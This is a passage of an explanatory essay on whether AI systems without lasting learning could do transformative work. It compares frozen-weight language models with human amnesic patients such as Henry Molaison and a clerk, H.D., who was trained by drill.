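# How far AI systems without lasting learning can go in doing transformative work

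## What it means for an AI system, or a person, to stop forming lasting memories

Most AI models stop learning when their developer finishes training them. A language model that works through a hard problem in March will have no memory of it in April unless somebody saved notes. People who forecast AI disagree about how much this matters. Some think a system must learn on the job, as a new employee does, before it can transform the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models still lack the core of learning that a general intelligence would need. Others expect long context windows and good notes to be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, thinks models could have a transformational impact without learning on the job. People with anterograde amnesia, which can follow certain brain injuries,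 are in a roughly similar position. They keep old knowledge but form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. What they manage to do is some evidence of what AI could do without lasting learning, though its value depends on how closely the two conditions match.

### Weights, context window and external memory

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start random. During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode French grammar, organic chemistry and Python syntax, all spread across the same numbers, with no separate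 entry for each fact. The developer then freezes the weights, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them.

A frozen model can still respond to new material, since its output depends on the text in front of it as well as on its weights. The maximum length of that text is called the context window. Boaz Barak (2023), in *Memento and Large Language Models*, put ChatGPT's limit then at 2,048 tokens for question and answer together, or roughly 1,500 words. Several companies now offer one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels, according to Transformer. A model can learn from material in the window. Given a few examples of an invented notation, for instance, it will often continue using the notation correctly. OpenAI demonstrated this in-context learning with GPT-3 in 2020. Because the weights don't change, the model keeps what it learned only as long as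 the text stays in the window.

External memory is everything the system can consult outside the model, such as notes, files and databases. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, stores the text and later copies the relevant parts back into the context window. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same division between knowledge in weights, the short-lived state of a running session, and plain text that a system retrieves. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in moving from weights to notes to the window: information becomes easier to write and inspect, but recall becomes less dependable and space runs out sooner.

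They also see two limits on the context window. First, even a million tokens is finite, and models use material unevenly depending on where it sits in the window, so doubling the length does not double what the model can use. Second, when the window fills, the harness replaces its contents with a summary, a step called compaction, which loses information. For example, an agent may have chosen an odd-looking piece of code because the obvious version ran slowly. If the summary leaves out the reason, the agent can later "fix" the code and lose the speed gain without noticing.

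### Five arrangements

A line of notation from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, helps to sort the possibilities. Let θ stand for a system's weights, s for everything it stores outside them, and e for new experience. A learning step uses e to turn the pair (θ, s) into a new pair (θ′, s′). With frozen weights θ′ = θ, and only s can change. Five arrangements cover most of the ground between a model with no memory and one that never stops learning:

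1. Fixed weights with context only. The model has its training and the current text. When the session ends, the system is exactly what it was before.
2. Fixed weights with notes. The system writes to files during one session and reads them in the next. The notes can be facts, lessons from failures or working programs: Voyager, an early agent of this type, wrote code for each skill it mastered and kept the code in a library for reuse.
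3. Periodic retraining by the developer. Every so often the developer trains a new version on newer data and releases it to everyone. Between releases the weights stay fixed.
4. Small weight updates per user or task. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a thin correction on top of them. For a square block of weights 4,096 on a side, some 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Google lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way.
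5. Continuous weight updates. The system changes its own weights as it works, and the changes persist.

The first two are static-weight systems, and so is the third for as long as a release stays in service. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe in-context learning and memory features as already widely used, and weight changes after deployment as still being researched. The best-known research designs for continuous updating come from Google. Titans (December 2024) adds a small memory module to a frozen core, and the module adjusts its own weights whenever the input is surprising. Nested Learning (2025) updates layers at different speeds, so that fast layers absorb new information while slow ones stay stable. To test Nested Learning, the researchers trained models with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch, and also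 built layers of different speeds into an existing model with 8 billion. These models are much smaller than one large commercial model, which has an estimated trillion weights.

Researchers call this area "continual learning," but they use the term in two senses. *Continual Learning Exam* and Hou and colleagues count saved notes as continual learning if they improve later work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reserves the term for changes to the model's weights, and treats consulting a file as looking something up. The narrower sense suits the dispute better, because people disagree about whether saved notes are enough, not about whether a developer can give them to a model.

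The benchmark provides one early measurement. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 chains of five work assignments each, covering 89 occupations, in which later assignments build on what an agent could have learned in earlier ones. All the agents had frozen weights and kept notes and other stored material between tasks. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.67 percent of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the chains, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. That is a low score for a practised professional, but it is hard to tell from it how well notes work. An agent that fails one assignment never reaches the later ones in its chain, so the score reflects both the difficulty of the work and failure to reuse experience.

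### Why a day's experience is hard to put into weights

In 1989 researchers showed that a network trained on one task and then on another could lose its ability to do the first, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. Calculus shows why this happens. Let g_old be the gradient of the network's error on old material, meaning the direction of weight change that raises that error fastest, and let g_new be the gradient of its error on new material. One training step on the new material changes the weights by −η g_new, where η is a small step size, so the error on the old material changes by about −η (g_old · g_new). If the two gradients are at right angles, the product is zero and the old ability is unharmed. If they roughly agree, the step improves the old ability too. If they conflict, the old error rises, and training doesn't correct it because the new data don't test the old ability.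 Thousands of such steps can ruin an ability that took months to train.

Most remedies change some part of that expression. Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training, which puts g_old back into the update. Other methods remove the component of g_new that conflicts with earlier tasks, or penalise changes to the weights that old abilities depend on most. Others leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones, as LoRA does.

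Researchers disagree about how severe forgetting remains in large models. Hou and colleagues report work by Luo and others in which continued fine-tuning damaged reasoning and reading comprehension, with greater damage as models grew from one to seven billion parameters. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that size helps because wider networks have sparser gradients that lie closer to right angles to one another. He also notes that pretrained networks forget less than untrained ones, and that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would fail if each stage erased the last. These positions are partly compatible, because some of the measured loss is recoverable and the amount of forgetting depends on the training method. Zheng and others found that part of the loss comes from the model's disrupted sense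 of what the task requires, while the underlying knowledge remains intact. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, tends to keep it close to the original, whereas fine-tuning on outside examples can change it much more.

Lampinen's argument from training stages seems right but incomplete. Engineers prepare those stages carefully and can check the model after each one, but nobody prepares a working day that way. Suppose an agent spends eight hours finding a fault in a company's billing software. The record runs to hundreds of pages, most of it dead ends, and the lesson may be one sentence about how the company stores dates. Training on the raw record would make the model more likely to repeat the dead ends as well as apply the lesson. Somebody, or some program, has to identify the lesson, turn it into training examples, and check that the model can use it in a case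 that looks different. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that current methods still depend on people supplying neatly packaged data. Lampinen likewise finds no universal method for carrying what a model has learned in context beyond that context. He lists candidates, such as training a model to answer without its notes as it would have answered with them, but leaves open whether they will be enough.

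Practical problems might also lead a company to hold off on lasting learning, even after researchers had a version that worked. A developer can serve millions of people from one set of weights. Keeping separate weights for each user, or updating the weights every day, would make that more expensive and technically harder. Updating from everybody's conversations at once would let malicious users teach the model whatever they liked. Mistakes would also be harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

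### What "transformative" means, and what it requires

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supplied the definition of transformative AI that much of the forecasting debate uses. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later reported that most people who met this short version misunderstood it (Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, set out to clear the matter up). The original essay already had a more detailed test. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counted an AI system as transformative if it met any one of three conditions:

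- it could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a change;
- it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages;
- it was itself the main driver of such a change, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs requires breadth, and many jobs involve learning the habits of a particular workplace. But a system could meet the scientific condition in a single field while being hopeless at everything else, and Karnofsky says explicitly that transformative AI might lack many human abilities. So a person could consistently believe that lasting learning is necessary for replacing most office workers but not for a revolution in materials science.

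A step is on the critical path to a goal if nobody can reach the goal without it. Other steps only bring the date forward. Much of the case for lasting learning shows that it would be useful, which almost everyone accepts, but not that it is on the critical path. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged that the systems of September 2025 could not automate cognitive work on a large scale, and listed insufficient adaptability among the reasons, along with unreliability and a low capacity for original insight. This is evidence of a real gap, but it doesn't establish that weight updates are the only way to close it, and the institute attributed much of the progress on these limits to greater computing power. Lampinen, who thinks continual learning is very important, grants that it is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a language model may find something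 new in a field of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently.

AI systems with static weights might do enough AI research to invent a workable form of lasting learning, and later systems that had it might then transform the economy. In that case, the transformation would involve lasting learning, but the lack of it today would not have delayed the transformation.

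### Human memory, fast and slow

Psychologists divide human memory into kinds that the AI terms only partly match. Working memory holds a little information for a few seconds while a person uses it, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Declarative memory holds facts (semantic memory) and events (episodic memory) that a person can state. Procedural memory holds skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle, that people build up through repetition and often cannot put into words.

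Amnesia helped establish these divisions because it damages some kinds of memory and spares others. The injury is usually to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, and often to the tissue around it. *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* (Allen, 2018) reviews which abilities patients lose and which they keep. Patients may remember almost nothing after little more than 30 seconds of distraction, yet their language and movement stay relatively intact. They can repeat a short string of digits normally if nobody interrupts them, and they learn new skills by practice, but their memory for events consistently fails. Researchers disagree about whether they can learn new facts. Many patients know little about news since their injury, while some people who have had amnesia since infancy have learned a good deal about the world, apparently slowly. Most patients also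 have some retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the injury, which usually affects the most recent years most.

That last pattern suggests that memories move from where they first form. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain pairs a fast learner with a slow one. The hippocampus records a single experience at once, in patterns of activity that overlap little, so a new record does not overwrite an old one. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns gradually and extracts general rules. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them along with older material. This is the brain's version of replay, and it addresses the same problem seen in the gradients, because a slow learner with shared connections can take in new material without overwriting the old if the two are mixed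 and the new arrives in small doses.

A language model has something like the slow learner, which its developer switches off at release, and something like working memory in its context window. It has no counterpart to the hippocampus to carry anything from one to the other. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of anterograde amnesia, which Behrouz had already used in a 2025 paper. It proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model transfers recent knowledge into more stable weights.

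In January 2023 Barak, a computer scientist, likened ChatGPT to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. He also mentioned Henry Molaison, the most famous real patient with this condition. Barak then asked whether such a system could carry out an arbitrarily long computation in pieces, each needing only a small context. In principle it can, since a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite internal state and reads its memory one cell at a time. Even a machine that makes errors can compute reliably with suitable checking. The inability to form new memories is therefore not an absolute barrier for a system that can keep notes. Whether such a system would succeed in practice remains an open question, because Leonard has to work out for himself what is worth writing down, whereas a Turing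 machine starts with a correct program.

### Where the comparison fails

Amnesic people keep procedural learning, so a patient who practises a task every day for a month gets better at it, even if each session feels like the first. A model with frozen weights doesn't improve with practice, apart from whatever its notes add. When a patient does well after long practice, that success may depend on a kind of learning the model lacks, so a system that receives small weight updates is a closer AI counterpart.

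A person can keep about seven digits in working memory, while a model's context window can hold a million tokens or more. The units are not equivalent, since people group information into familiar chunks; Allen notes that amnesic patients, like everyone else, remember sentences better than random words. But the gap is too large for this difference to close it. An amnesic engineer loses track of the work when the phone rings, whereas a model can keep the full record of a long project in its window as it works. The model is hardly amnesic while that record fits, and begins to resemble the engineer only when the job outgrows the window.

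Amnesic patients are also an imperfect comparison for AI systems because their injuries seldom affect only memory. A model's weights are static because its developer chose to freeze them, and the rest of the system works as designed. Amnesia in people follows surgery, loss of oxygen, encephalitis, head injury, or the vitamin deficiency and brain damage that come with long alcoholism. In alcoholic cases, the damage can include the thalamus and may also affect the frontal lobes, which people need for planning. Some patients with hippocampal damage also do poorly on spatial tasks that last only a few seconds, or have trouble imagining a coherent scene. A patient who cannot hold a job may be failing for any of these reasons, so failures are weaker evidence of what losing new memories prevents than successes are of what remains possible without them. Interpreting even the successes requires knowing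 what each patient had lost, because Allen finds that the site and extent of the damage vary so much that results from one study are hard to generalise to the next.

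## Working from old knowledge alone: Henry Molaison, an artist, a cellist and a taxi driver

Four well-studied patients show how much people can do with what they knew before a brain injury, without notes to carry information from one day to the next. They are the nearest human counterpart to a model that has only its fixed weights and its context window. Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had done semi-skilled work. The other three were experts: an illustrator who also played the viola and flew planes, an orchestral cellist, and a London taxi driver.

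### Henry Molaison: intelligence without new memories

Molaison had severe epilepsy, with more than 50 major convulsions a year and minor attacks every day, even on nearly toxic doses of medication. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed part of the hippocampus and much of the tissue around it on both sides of his brain. The major convulsions fell to about one every two or three years, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of most things that happened to him. His memory of the year or two before the operation was also vague, but his older memories seemed intact.

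Molaison's intelligence did not decline. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) give his IQ in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* as 104 shortly before the operation, 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962. They think he improved because he was having fewer minor seizures. On a memory scale where the average is also about 100, he scored 64. He could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, rather low for someone of his intelligence but better than before surgery. P.B., a civil engineer with a similar amnesia, could repeat nine forwards and seven backwards, and still did complicated mental arithmetic quickly and accurately.

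Molaison could also adapt to new information if he used it straight away. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and works out the current rule from the examiner's feedback. The examiner changes the rule after ten correct answers in a row. In 1962 Molaison completed all six stages in 84 cards, and he seldom kept using a rule after it had stopped working. Milner and colleagues suspect that amnesia helped him, since he soon forgot the old rule. At the end he believed that he had used the same rule throughout. This is close to in-context learning, because the feedback changed what he did during the session but he could not recount those changes afterwards.

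He did well on another test that needed no lasting memory, in which he had to find a face in a confusing black-and-white pattern and judge its sex and approximate age. He got 40 of 44 right in under seven minutes. Eight men of his age averaged 36 and took nearly ten minutes.

He began to struggle when a task required more than he could hold in mind at once. In the visual maze, he had to find a hidden route across a board of metal bolt-heads by trial and error, and a click marked each mistake. In the touch maze, he traced a path with a stylus behind a curtain, and a bell rang when he took a wrong turn. After he failed both, the researchers shortened them to fit the sequence of turns within his immediate memory.

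| Maze | Choice points | Molaison's trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, full length | 28 | 215 | No improvement; comparable people need fewer than 25 trials |
| Visual, shortened | 8 | 125 | Little sign of learning |
| Visual, shortened again | Fewer than 8 | 155 | Reached three runs in a row without an error |
| Touch, full length | 10 | 80 | No reduction in errors; comparable people need about 30 trials |
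| Touch, cut in half | 5 | 300 | Errors fell over ten days, but he never managed three perfect runs in a row |

He kept some of what he had learned on the shortest visual maze. Six days after his previous session, he relearned it much faster than he had the first time, though he still made errors. The researchers then gave him 25 more trials on the slightly longer version, which began from the same starting point, and found no benefit. This is an early example of hyperspecific learning, in which a small change in the situation makes the learning useless.

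The maze results are less relevant to AI than they look, because a model could look up which turns had been right in a record of earlier runs. A record of 215 runs through 28 choice points would contain about 6,000 choices, plus the errors, and would take up a small part of a million-token context window.

He also kept some ability to learn from practice. Seven years after the operation he learned to draw while watching his hand in a mirror. In another test he tried to identify 20 objects from very sketchy drawings, then from gradually more complete ones. When he repeated the test an hour later, he made 48 percent fewer errors, although he did not remember having taken it. People of his age made 78 percent fewer on average, probably helped by remembering the names of the objects.

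### A job he could not describe

After his father died in December 1967, Molaison worked on weekdays at a state rehabilitation centre, doing monotonous work that the centre had designed for people with severe intellectual disabilities. In one typical task, he mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display. After six months he could not describe the place, the job or the route there. He could evidently do the work when it was in front of him, but Milner and colleagues do not report how fast or how well, so the case shows only that he could take part in a simple job under supervision.

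One morning in 1966, his father took him to see his mother in hospital. Later, on the drive to Boston for two weeks of tests, somebody asked him who had packed his suitcase. He thought it was his mother, but he had a vague feeling that something was wrong with one of his parents. He reasoned that if something was wrong with his mother, his father could have packed it, which was correct. By the next day the feeling had gone, and he said that it must have been his mother because "She always does these things." He could reason from what was in his mind at the time, and when that faded he fell back on old knowledge of what had usually been true.

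On the way home the researchers asked Molaison for directions. He promptly guided them to the street where he had lived before the operation, although he admitted that it was not the right address. He recognised his surroundings only within two blocks of his real home. A language model can make a similar mistake by answering from outdated training data, but it may not detect that anything is wrong.

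He could, however, draw an accurate floor plan of that home, a bungalow where he had lived for eight years. The researchers thought he picked up such things when they were constant and he met them repeatedly. But on three nights at the hospital, he rang for the night nurse to ask where he was and how he had got there. After 14 years, Milner and colleagues still considered him totally incapable of looking after himself.

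### The few facts he learned

In 1968 the researchers showed Molaison a half-dollar coin with John F. Kennedy's head on it. He recognised Kennedy and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, although this happened at least eight years after Molaison's operation. Asked who became president next, he said it "must have been the vice-president, because that's the law." He had learned one new fact and used old knowledge to infer another, but he could not name Lyndon Johnson.

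Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues (2004), in *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.*, studied this kind of learning through his favourite hobby, crosswords. He had done them since he was about 15 and was still solving two or more a day in his seventies. The researchers wrote several puzzles of 20 clues each. On clues about the world before 1953, he filled in 86 percent of the boxes correctly, close to the 90 percent that ten healthy people of his age and education managed on their first day. On a puzzle mostly about later events, he got 22 percent, compared with their 66 percent. He solved only clues from among the five that needed no knowledge from after 1953, and he did not improve over six days, even though he copied out the correct answers each time.

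A third puzzle gave newer clues for answers he already knew. One asked for the childhood disease that the Salk vaccine had treated. Molaison knew about polio, but the vaccine came after his operation. His score rose from 20 percent of the boxes on the first day to about 45 percent on the fifth, and he learned new connections for six answers, including "Warsaw" and "Gone with the Wind." When he tried the same puzzle about six months later, his score was back near where it had started, and it then improved again in much the same way.

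So he could attach a little new information to old knowledge, at least for a few days, but it is less clear how well he understood it. He had learned to answer "Astaire" to a clue about a male dancer who received a lifetime award in 1989, but could not do so when the clue said only "male American dancer." Skotko and colleagues consider three possible explanations. He may have learned a new fact about Fred Astaire and used the award to identify him, he may have needed the exact wording, or the shorter clue may have been too vague.

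Even after decades of seeing the same people, Molaison retained only fragments about them. In PBS's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*, the psychologist Suzanne Corkin, who worked with him for most of his life, recalls that he could pick her surname from a list of names beginning with C, but he couldn't say who Corkin was. Whenever they met, he felt that he knew her and said it was from high school. He spent his last 28 years in a nursing home and, according to MIT News, got used to the nurses and other residents but remembered none of their names.

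### No written reminders

Some amnesic people live and work with the help of diaries and notes, but MacKay, Johnson and Hadley (2013), in *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, found no evidence that Molaison ever made or used written reminders. They suggest that he may have found them hard to write and hard to understand later. At about 72, he took a test in which he had to describe each picture in a single sentence, using certain words. He made more uncorrected errors than eight matched people, such as calling a man "her," and often left his meaning unclear.

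This explanation is possible, but it isn't the only one. In the 1960s Milner and colleagues found that Molaison understood language normally and could repeat and rephrase complicated sentences. He also had little need to write things down, because other people remembered for him. Corkin (2013), in *Who Was H.M.?*, describes how his family and then the nursing-home staff kept track of what he had eaten, what medicines he needed and whether he should have a shower. If nobody taught him to keep notes and nothing depended on them, we can't tell much from their absence about whether he could have used them. His life is therefore evidence of what a person achieves without external memory, and someone with the same injury might achieve more with it.

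### Lonni Sue Johnson: how to paint, but not who painted

Lonni Sue Johnson, or L.S.J., had drawn six covers for *The New Yorker*. She also played the viola in amateur orchestras, knew a lot about American history, and had made more than 400 flights as a pilot. In December 2007, when she was 57, a herpes virus infected her brain and destroyed almost all of the hippocampus on both sides. It also severely damaged the outer part of the left temporal lobe. After the illness, she scored 34 out of 36 for copying a complicated figure, but zero for drawing it from memory ten minutes later.

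Unlike Molaison, she had also lost much of what she used to know. She could not recall a single episode from her life and was unsure whether she had ever been married, though she had been for about ten years. Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, tested her on her own subjects and compared her with people of similar age and training. She took each test twice. Shown 63 famous paintings, she named the artist for one the first time and two the second, while the others averaged 45. She named none of the composers of 61 pieces of classical music, while the others averaged 26. When she could choose from three composers, she did no better than chance. On 46 questions about American history and government, she got about 19 right and the comparison group got 42.

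Yet she could still make art. Her drawings remained recognisably hers, and she began to combine pictures with word puzzles. She could sight-read unfamiliar music on the viola and play it quite well, improvising passages that suited its style. Gregory and colleagues describe these abilities from observation but give no scores. They don't say whether an editor would have found her new drawings as good as her old ones. Improvising in a familiar style is also only a modest form of invention. Researchers have tested creativity more directly in other amnesic people.

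The same team at Johns Hopkins University later tested her knowledge of how to do things. Lab Manager's *How a Woman with Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes four spoken tests, of about 80 questions each, on the techniques, equipment and vocabulary of art, music, flying and driving. The questions included how to remove excess paint from a watercolour and how to touch a string to produce a harmonic. She scored almost as high as experienced people in art and driving, and lower than they did but well above novices in music and flying. She could list the steps that keep a plane from stalling, although she had not flown since her illness.

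Barbara Landau, one of the researchers, argues that this knowledge is declarative, since Johnson can put it into words. Procedural memory is the usual explanation for preserved skills in amnesia, but it doesn't explain how she can describe preparing a palette. Her case suggests that a skill and the facts needed to practise it can survive together when other facts about the same field are lost. It doesn't show that she could still fly safely, because a pilot has to remember a clearance from air traffic control and which fuel tank she has already switched to, and a spoken test of technique requires neither.

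### P.M.: a cellist who still recognised music

The cellist P.M. had played in major German orchestras before the same kind of infection damaged his brain in 2005. Finke, Esfahani and Ploner examined him when he was 68 and reported the results in *Preservation of musical memory in an amnesic professional cellist* (2012). He could not name a German river or chancellor, a famous cellist, or any composer except Beethoven. He remembered no relatives or friends apart from his brother and his full-time carer. But he could still sight-read and play.

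The researchers then tested his memory for music by playing him pairs of excerpts and asking which sounded more familiar. Guessing would give a score of about 50 percent. Five string players from the Berlin Philharmonic and five amateur musicians took the same tests.

- In the first test, each pair had one well-known piece from before his illness and one written after it. He chose correctly 93 percent of the time, and the other musicians 92 percent.
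- Style might have given those answers away, so the second test paired famous and obscure pieces from the same period. He scored 90 percent and they scored 97. The difference was not statistically significant, although with so few people the test could easily miss a small loss.
- In the third test, he had to recognise pieces he had first heard 90 minutes earlier, all of them written after 2005. He scored 77 percent and they scored 79.

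That last result is surprising for somebody with severe amnesia. On similar tests with new faces and objects he scored 55 and 50 percent, about what guessing would give, while the others scored over 90. Finke and colleagues conclude that musical memory depends on partly separate networks in the brain, but acknowledge that a lifetime of training may have helped to preserve his.

Gregory and colleagues caution that the type of question may explain some of the difference in P.M.'s results, because he did well when he had to recognise music and badly when he had to recall names and facts. This is a fair objection to comparing his old knowledge of music with his old knowledge of everything else. It is weaker for new material, because he had to recognise the faces and objects too and still failed.

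The case is weaker evidence about professional work than it first appears. Finke and colleagues measured how well P.M. recognised music, and mention his playing in a single sentence. In KALW's *An Amnesia Patient's Strange Power Of Recall* (2011), the presenter says that P.M. would not play for the doctors. He had stopped being regularly involved with music when he became ill. Nobody tested whether he could rehearse a symphony over a week and remember on Friday what the conductor had asked for on Monday. He is also a poor example of someone working from old knowledge alone, because he could still form some new memories in the field he knew best.

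### T.T.: a taxi driver on main roads and side streets

To get a licence, drivers of London's black cabs must pass a test called the Knowledge. Mind Hacks' *London cabbie navigates with hippocampus damage* (2007) explains that they memorise the city's streets and learn to work out the best route between any two places without a map. The driver T.T. had passed the test long before his hippocampus was damaged on both sides.

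Maguire, Nannery and Spiers (2006), in *Navigation around London by a taxi driver with bilateral hippocampal lesions*, tested him and other taxi drivers in an interactive computer simulation of central London. He knew the landmarks and where they were relative to one another, could work out which way he was facing, and could drive some of the routes. He depended heavily on the main roads, Britain's A roads, and got lost when a route left them for smaller streets.

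T.T. had learned both the main roads and the small streets long before his injury, so his mistakes can't be explained by a failure to learn anything new about London. Maguire and colleagues think the hippocampus continues to help with detailed maps of places people learned long ago, so damage to it removes the detail but leaves the outline. If they are right, T.T. had lost part of his old knowledge or part of his access to it. His case doesn't suggest that a frozen model would know the main roads but forget the side streets.

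### What old knowledge was enough for

These people did best at tasks they could finish in one sitting, in a field they already knew, with most of the problem in front of them. A musician who is sight-reading has the next bar on the page, and Molaison could see each card as he sorted it. When he did a crossword, the grid also showed which answers he had already found, so he could look away, forget what he had been doing and carry on from the letters in the boxes. An unfinished drawing records progress in much the same way.

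Having everything in view did not always help. Molaison did badly at finding a simple shape hidden inside a complicated one. Milner and colleagues wondered whether he had trouble keeping the first shape in mind while he studied the second, but they also thought he might have had the problem before his operation. Johnson's working memory was below average. Expertise may have helped these patients partly by reducing how much they had to hold in mind, just as a familiar musical phrase is easier to keep in mind than the same number of random notes.

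Molaison's old knowledge did not let him follow a changing situation from one day to the next, find his way to a new home or build on a previous day's work. The tests of the three experts support the claim that people can use expert knowledge without being able to add much to it. But most of those tests were over within minutes, and the longest delay in P.M.'s was 90 minutes, so they do not show whether an expert in that condition could complete a weeks-long project without help, write a textbook or run a laboratory.

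### How much of the failure came from amnesia

Some of the most striking failures came mainly from the loss of old knowledge rather than an inability to learn. Johnson could not name Van Gogh because the infection had damaged what she used to know. Loss of old knowledge also explains P.M.'s failure with the German rivers, and probably T.T.'s with the side streets. These failures are not evidence against static-weight systems, because those systems don't lose old knowledge.

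Molaison is the clearest of the four cases, since most of his old knowledge survived and his intelligence was above average, but memory loss was not his only impairment. The surgeon had also removed the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and Molaison seldom mentioned hunger and did not report pain. Years of epilepsy medication damaged his cerebellum, which slowed his movements. Milner and colleagues argue convincingly that a loss of drive could not account for his forgetting, but it could help explain why he did so little with the abilities he kept. Someone with the same memory loss but more initiative, or a profession to return to, might have done more.

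His inability to say anything about his job after six months is harder to explain away, because he had his full vocabulary, a good IQ and daily exposure to the work. A model without notes would start each session in the same position, and would lack the slow learning through which he eventually came to know the floor plan of his house. People with amnesia have two obvious ways to do better without repairing the injury. They can write things down, or they can practise one job until they retain some of it, as an amnesic woman called H.D. did over months of training.

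## Months of drill: an amnesic woman learns an office job

H.D. had worked for nine years as a clerk at a large company in Toronto when a herpes virus infected her brain in June 1980 and left her severely amnesic. Her employer moved her to a simpler post that required little memory, then warned in February 1986 that this post would soon disappear. Two psychologists at the University of Toronto, who knew her from earlier research, agreed to train her for another. *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia* (Glisky and Schacter, 1987) describes how several months of drill taught her to enter data into a computer as fast as experienced clerks. She later learned a much harder version of the job and worked full time. Unlike Molaison and the three experts, who relied mostly on what they already knew, H.D. had to learn nearly everything about her new work.

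### Her memory and her concentration

H.D. was 32 and had finished secondary school. Her IQ was 84, with 79 on the verbal part and 95 on the rest. She scored 65 on the memory scale on which Molaison scored 64. Half an hour after hearing short stories, copying line drawings and studying pairs of unrelated words, she could recall none of them. Two hours after looking at 16 pictures, she recognised nine, but she also thought she had seen nine that were new, so she was guessing. Her husband went with her whenever she left home, including to and from work, and did almost all the housework.

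Her attention was much better than her memory. She could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, and like Molaison she completed all six stages of the card-sorting test. Glisky and Schacter think her ability to concentrate and check her own answers was important to her success. They warn that patients with frontal-lobe damage often lack this ability.

They also considered her amnesia milder than Molaison's, because her memory score was only about 20 points below her IQ, whereas his was more than 50 points below his. This comparison may understate her loss, since the infection had probably lowered her IQ as well. But other evidence suggests that Molaison found it harder to learn facts. The review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (2020) describes an experiment in which Gabrieli and colleagues tried to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian." He had learned none of them when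 they stopped after 20 trials. Healthy people needed about seven trials, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335.

### The method of vanishing cues

Amnesic people often can't say which words they have just studied, but seeing the first few letters helps bring those words to mind. After reading a list that includes "chair," for example, they complete "cha" with "chair" as often as anyone else. In *Learning and Retention of Computer-Related Vocabulary in Memory-Impaired Patients*, Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986) used this ability as the basis for a teaching technique called the method of vanishing cues.

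In one exercise from H.D.'s training, the computer showed "The display is divided into nine columns or ____" and she had to type "fields." If she didn't know the word or typed a wrong one, the computer gave her the letter F, then FI, then FIE, until she got it. The next time the sentence came up, the computer started with one letter fewer than she had needed before, and added letters again if that was too few. She had learned the sentence when she could complete it with no letters. Every attempt ended with the right answer, so she could work alone and at her own pace without getting stuck.

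The technique had already worked with other patients. Glisky and Schacter, in *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Patients with Organic Memory Disorders*, report that four people, including H.D., learned 20 to 30 computer terms. They learned faster this way than by plain repetition, though much more slowly than healthy people. One learned almost all the terms but could not remember having done the task. In another experiment, four patients with head injuries learned to write, edit and save simple programs. They needed 26 to 154 trials to master each lesson, compared with 10 to 28 for healthy people.

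Patients also kept these skills for up to nine months, as Glisky and Schacter (1988) found in *Long-term retention of computer learning by patients with memory disorders*. By contrast, attempts to improve amnesic people's memory in general, through exercises or tricks such as visual imagery, had produced little that patients could use in daily life. H.D.'s training did not improve her general memory either, and she scored 63 on the memory scale afterwards.

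### Entering meter cards

Customers who rented copying machines from the company sent back a card each month with their meter readings. A clerk had to type some of the information on each card into a computer display with nine columns, two of which stayed blank. The headings on the card and the screen did not always match. The column headed "DOC #," for instance, took the last six digits of the card's eight-digit serial number. The date went in with the year first, so 12/85 became 85 12.

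H.D. began by completing 28 sentences for each card. Four of them, for the "DOC #" column, covered what the heading stood for, where the number was on the card, how many of its last digits to use, and what the number was on the card in front of her. At first she needed as many as 60 letter hints and 55 minutes to enter one card. She did so badly that the researchers seriously doubted whether to continue. After six sessions and 30 cards, she needed no hints and took about nine minutes a card.

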